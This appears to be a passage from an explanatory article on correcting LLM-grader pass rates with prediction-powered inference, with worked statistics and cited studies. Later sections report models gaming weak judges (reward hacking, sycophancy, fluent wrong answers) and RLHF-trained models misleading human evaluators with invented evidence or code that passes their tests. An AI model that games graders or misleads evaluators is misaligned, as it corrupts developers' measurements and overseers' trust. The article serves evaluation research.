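The grader's 90% is precise but biased. The people's 75% has no such bias, but it depends on which 400 outputs happened to be in the sample. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines the two:

estimate = (average of f over all N outputs) + (average of Y − f over the n checked outputs)

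Here f is the grader's verdict on an output and Y is the human verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The first average is 0.90. In the sample of 400, the grader passed 64 outputs that people failed, and it failed 4 that people passed, so the second average is (4 − 64)/400 = −0.15. The corrected pass rate is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75, or 75%.

The human judgements alone give the same figure because the grader happened to pass exactly 90% of the sample. Suppose the sample had contained slightly too many good outputs, so that the grader passed 368 and people passed 308. The human judgements alone would then give 77%. But the grader passed 92% of the sample and only 90% of all outputs, which suggests that the sample was too favourable. The corrected estimate is still 0.90 + (0.77 − 0.92) = 0.75, or 75%.

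The variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would differ from one sample to another, is

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

Var(f) is the variance of the grader's verdicts, and Var(Y − f) is the variance of the differences between the human verdicts and the grader's. In the example, these variances are 0.09 and 0.1475. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression, √(0.09/100,000 + 0.1475/400), or 1.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 71% to 79%.

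The human sample alone has a standard error of √(0.1875/400), or 2.2 points. Without the grader, people would have to judge about 507 outputs to match the precision of the combined estimate, so the grader's 100,000 verdicts replace only about 107 human ones. Running the grader on more outputs would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining variance comes from the second term.

A better grader would help much more. If the two kinds of disagreement had numbered 12 and 4, people would have passed 352 of the 400, and the corrected rate would be 88%. The standard error would be 1.0 points, compared with 1.6 for the human sample alone. Reaching the same precision with human judgements alone would take about 1,060 of them.

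The method allows for an inaccurate grader, but it assumes that the checked outputs come from the same distribution as the rest and that the grader is independent of the checked sample. If developers adjust the grader's instructions until it agrees with people on the 400 checked outputs, it will probably agree less well on the others, and the correction will be too small.

The human verdicts must also come from people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored only 15 of the 54 code directories used to test a judge. A model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39, so the reported agreement is mostly between models.

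With a poor grader, the combined estimate can be less precise than the human sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying f by a weight λ in both averages. At λ = 0 the estimate ignores the grader, and at λ = 1 it is the original formula. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains. When N is much larger than n, the best value of λ is close to the covariance of Y and f divided by Var(f). In the example this is 0.065/0.09, or 0.72, and the combined estimate from 400 judgements is then about as precise as one from 533 judgements without the grader.

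### How much human work a grader can save

With the best weight and unlimited automatic verdicts, n human judgements give an estimate as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) human judgements would alone, where ρ is the correlation between the human verdicts and the grader's. In the example, the grader agrees with people on 83% of outputs, but ρ² is only 0.25. When people and the grader both pass most outputs, they will often agree by chance, so the agreement rate overstates how useful the grader is.

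*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the same relationship to plan evaluations. If the desired precision requires M human judgements without the grader, it requires at least M(1 − ρ²) with it. For M = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, that minimum is 60, and with 2,000 automatic verdicts, 65 human judgements are enough. A poor grader helps very little. For M = 100 and ρ² = 0.1, doubling the automatic verdicts from 200 to 400 reduces the human judgements needed from 95 to 92.

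Kim also suggests assigning more human reviews to the kinds of output on which the grader is less reliable. In one example with two groups of 500 outputs, the most efficient design uses 33 reviews in the group where ρ² is 0.8 and 61 in the group where it is 0.3. However, in Kim's comparisons this approach saved at most 12.9% of the reviews needed when both groups are reviewed at the same rate.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of correct labels needed, regardless of how the judge's bias is removed or how many automatic verdicts are used. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge.

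Without a correction, an accurate judge can rank models wrongly. Suppose several models correctly answer every yes-or-no question the judge gets right, plus some it gets wrong. Each extra correct answer differs from the judge's and counts as a mistake, so the best model comes last. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, to grade ten leading models. The resulting order was very different from the true one. Without further assumptions, a judge would have to agree with the correct labels more than 99% of the time to rank models that differ by about two points.

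Combining many model judges helps less than combining the same number of independent ones, because they often make the same errors. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models label pairs of sentences, for example by whether one follows from the other. They compared how often the panel chose each label with how often people did. On three datasets, the panel was about as close to the human distribution as a random group of 2.3 to 3.8 people would be. They estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would come no closer than four people would. In panels of five or seven, swapping one or two of the strongest but redundant models for less similar ones made the errors more varied and slightly raised accuracy.

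### Costs and results in practice

Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested the method on shopping searches by estimating what share of the top four results were relevant. The table shows the effect of adding verdicts from two Claude models on 60,000 searches to 30 searches labelled by humans. The last column is calculated from the squared standard errors.

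| Labels | Standard error | Cost of the model's verdicts | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 human labels | 4.45 | – | 30 |
| With Claude 3 Haiku | 3.86 | $79 | About 40 |
| With Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.50 | $946 | About 48 |

Sonnet's verdicts therefore cost about $50 for each human label they replaced, and Haiku's about $8. That could be worth paying if a doctor had to check each output, but probably not for judging whether a product matches a search. However, Divekar found that 3,000 automatic verdicts gave nearly the same standard error as 60,000, and using only 3,000 would cut Sonnet's cost to about $2.50 per replaced label.

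Divekar ranked three versions of a live search system by combining 100 human labels, which took experts two hours, with 8,400 automatic verdicts. An A/B test confirmed the ranking, and the winning version raised daily sales by about 4%. The automatic verdicts alone could not separate the versions, because they overrated all three by similar amounts.

Developers can also choose how many outputs people should judge from the relative costs. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the best share for a fixed budget:

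share judged by people = √[ (c_f/c_Y) × E(Y − f)² / (Var(Y) − E(Y − f)²) ]

Here c_f and c_Y are the costs of an automatic and a human verdict, and E(Y − f)² is the average squared difference between the two. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this is the rate of disagreement. If a human verdict costs 100 times as much as an automatic one, people should judge about 31% of outputs when the disagreements number 64 and 4, but only 8% when they number 12 and 4. When E(Y − f)² is close to or above Var(Y), the automatic verdicts are not worth their cost, and people should judge every output.

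In one test on Chatbot Arena, a collection of comparisons between chatbots, this approach reached the same error with about 40% of the usual budget. But the "human" verdicts in that test came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the verdicts checked against them came from a smaller model trained to imitate it, so the result is weak evidence of how much the approach would save on human labelling. The approach also improved estimates on a question-answering dataset with real human labels, though choosing which outputs to check by the grader's uncertainty was little better there than choosing at random.

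A stronger model does not necessarily predict people's preferences well. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If both answers in a comparison were equally likely to win, the squared correlation (ρ²) between the model's judgements and people's would be about 0.13. At that level, 400 human judgements combined with the model's predictions would be about as informative as 462 human judgements alone. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to find comparisons where the model was likely to agree with people.

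Most of these methods assume a fixed sampling scheme, but some ranking platforms use earlier results to choose which pair of models to compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to this case.

### Why the correction expires after training

Once developers train a model on a grader's verdicts, they need a new sample of human judgements. Training shifts the model towards outputs the grader passes, including those it passes by mistake. The old sample measures how often the grader was wrong about outputs the model no longer produces.

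In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured this with school mathematics problems that have known answers. Small models received rewards from a judge that could read the problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer. The table covers the smallest trained model, which has half a billion parameters. The last column shows the result of applying the correction from before training to the judge's later verdicts.

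| Judge | Accepted before and after | Correct before and after | Estimate with the old correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% | 65% |

Before training, the 3B judge's acceptance rate was 24 percentage points too high. Subtracting those 24 points from its later rate of 91% gives an estimated accuracy of 67%, but only 25% of the answers were correct. The standard error does not reflect this gap, because it is calculated as if the checked outputs still represented the rest.

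During training, the 7B judge went from accepting 16% of wrong answers to accepting 47%, and the 3B judge went from 27% to 86%. Many of the wrong answers they accepted were fluent and almost right. One solution, which added 5, 8 and 28, was correct until the last step, where it gave 31 instead of 41. Rewards based on the true answers did not detectably improve the smallest model either, so the judges don't fully explain its lack of progress. A model three times its size gained 5.4 points with rewards based on the true answers, but made no comparable gain with rewards from the judges.

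### Rare but serious failures

A random sample can easily miss rare failures. If one output in 1,000 is seriously harmful, a set of 100,000 outputs contains about 100 harmful ones, but a random sample of 400 will include none of them about 67% of the time. People would have to judge about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Training can make such failures common. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use a standard model of reinforcement learning in which

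new probability of an output ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

where β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's outputs are bad but the judge gives them a reward of 1, while all other outputs receive 0. With β = 10, training multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(10), or about 22,000. Bad outputs then make up 96% of the total. A check before training would probably have found the judge excellent.

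Dandapanthula and colleagues propose a remedy called envelope sampling, which directs human labels to outputs that training might make common. In one version, developers first train a trial copy of the model on the uncorrected judge. They sample its outputs, favouring the less likely ones, and ask people to label them. They then use the labels to correct the judge and train the real model on the corrected judge. This reduced reward hacking in experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, but the same procedure with ordinary outputs did not. The theory assumes that the judge is already fairly close to human judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that this is usually impossible to verify.

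Targeted checks can also help estimate the overall failure rate if developers record how likely they were to check each output. Suppose that people check half of the outputs that a filter marks as suspicious and 1% of the others. Each disagreement between grader and human then gets a weight of 2 if the output was marked and 100 if it was not. Without these weights, the estimate would be too high. Every output must also have some chance of being checked, or failures that the filter never marks will stay hidden.

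### When people are wrong

One objection to all these methods is that human judgement is itself a proxy. People can approve a wrong answer because it sounds convincing, and training a model on their approval may teach it to produce such answers.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with long reading passages and programming problems. They trained models on automatic rewards meant to imitate human approval, then asked people to judge the answers. For the reading questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

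| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. Some answers to reading questions used cherry-picked or invented evidence. Some programs passed the evaluators' tests but were wrong on other inputs.

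Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found serious problems in the reading experiments. The training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from them. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. When the researchers supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

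The original researchers reply, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that shortened inputs are common in practice and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to read it. Some real training may be like this, but withholding the passage makes the result much weaker evidence about training in which the model and the reward model have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and not the human study, so their work doesn't change the finding that these evaluators approved more wrong answers from the trained models. It does cast doubt on how often ordinary training produces such models.

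*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar conflict between approval and honesty. Training on human feedback raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. This test measured the language of the answers, not whether people believed them.

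Prediction-powered inference does not correct mistakes in the human verdicts. If Y is a three-minute verdict, the 75% in the worked example is the share of outputs that hurried people approve, and the standard error of 1.9 points does not include their errors. Dorner and colleagues note that their mathematics also applies when the cheap verdicts come from crowdworkers and the expensive ones from experts, so developers can use the same method to correct crowdworkers' verdicts with experts' verdicts.

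Suppose experts with plenty of time check another 100 outputs that evaluators have also judged. The evaluators passed 75 and the experts 60, with 17 outputs passed only by the evaluators and 2 only by the experts. This lowers the corrected pass rate from 75% to 60% and raises its standard error to about 4.5 points. The experts' 100 verdicts alone would have given a standard error of 4.9 points, so with evaluators this unreliable, adding even 400 quick human judgements and 100,000 automatic ones to 100 careful ones improves precision only slightly.
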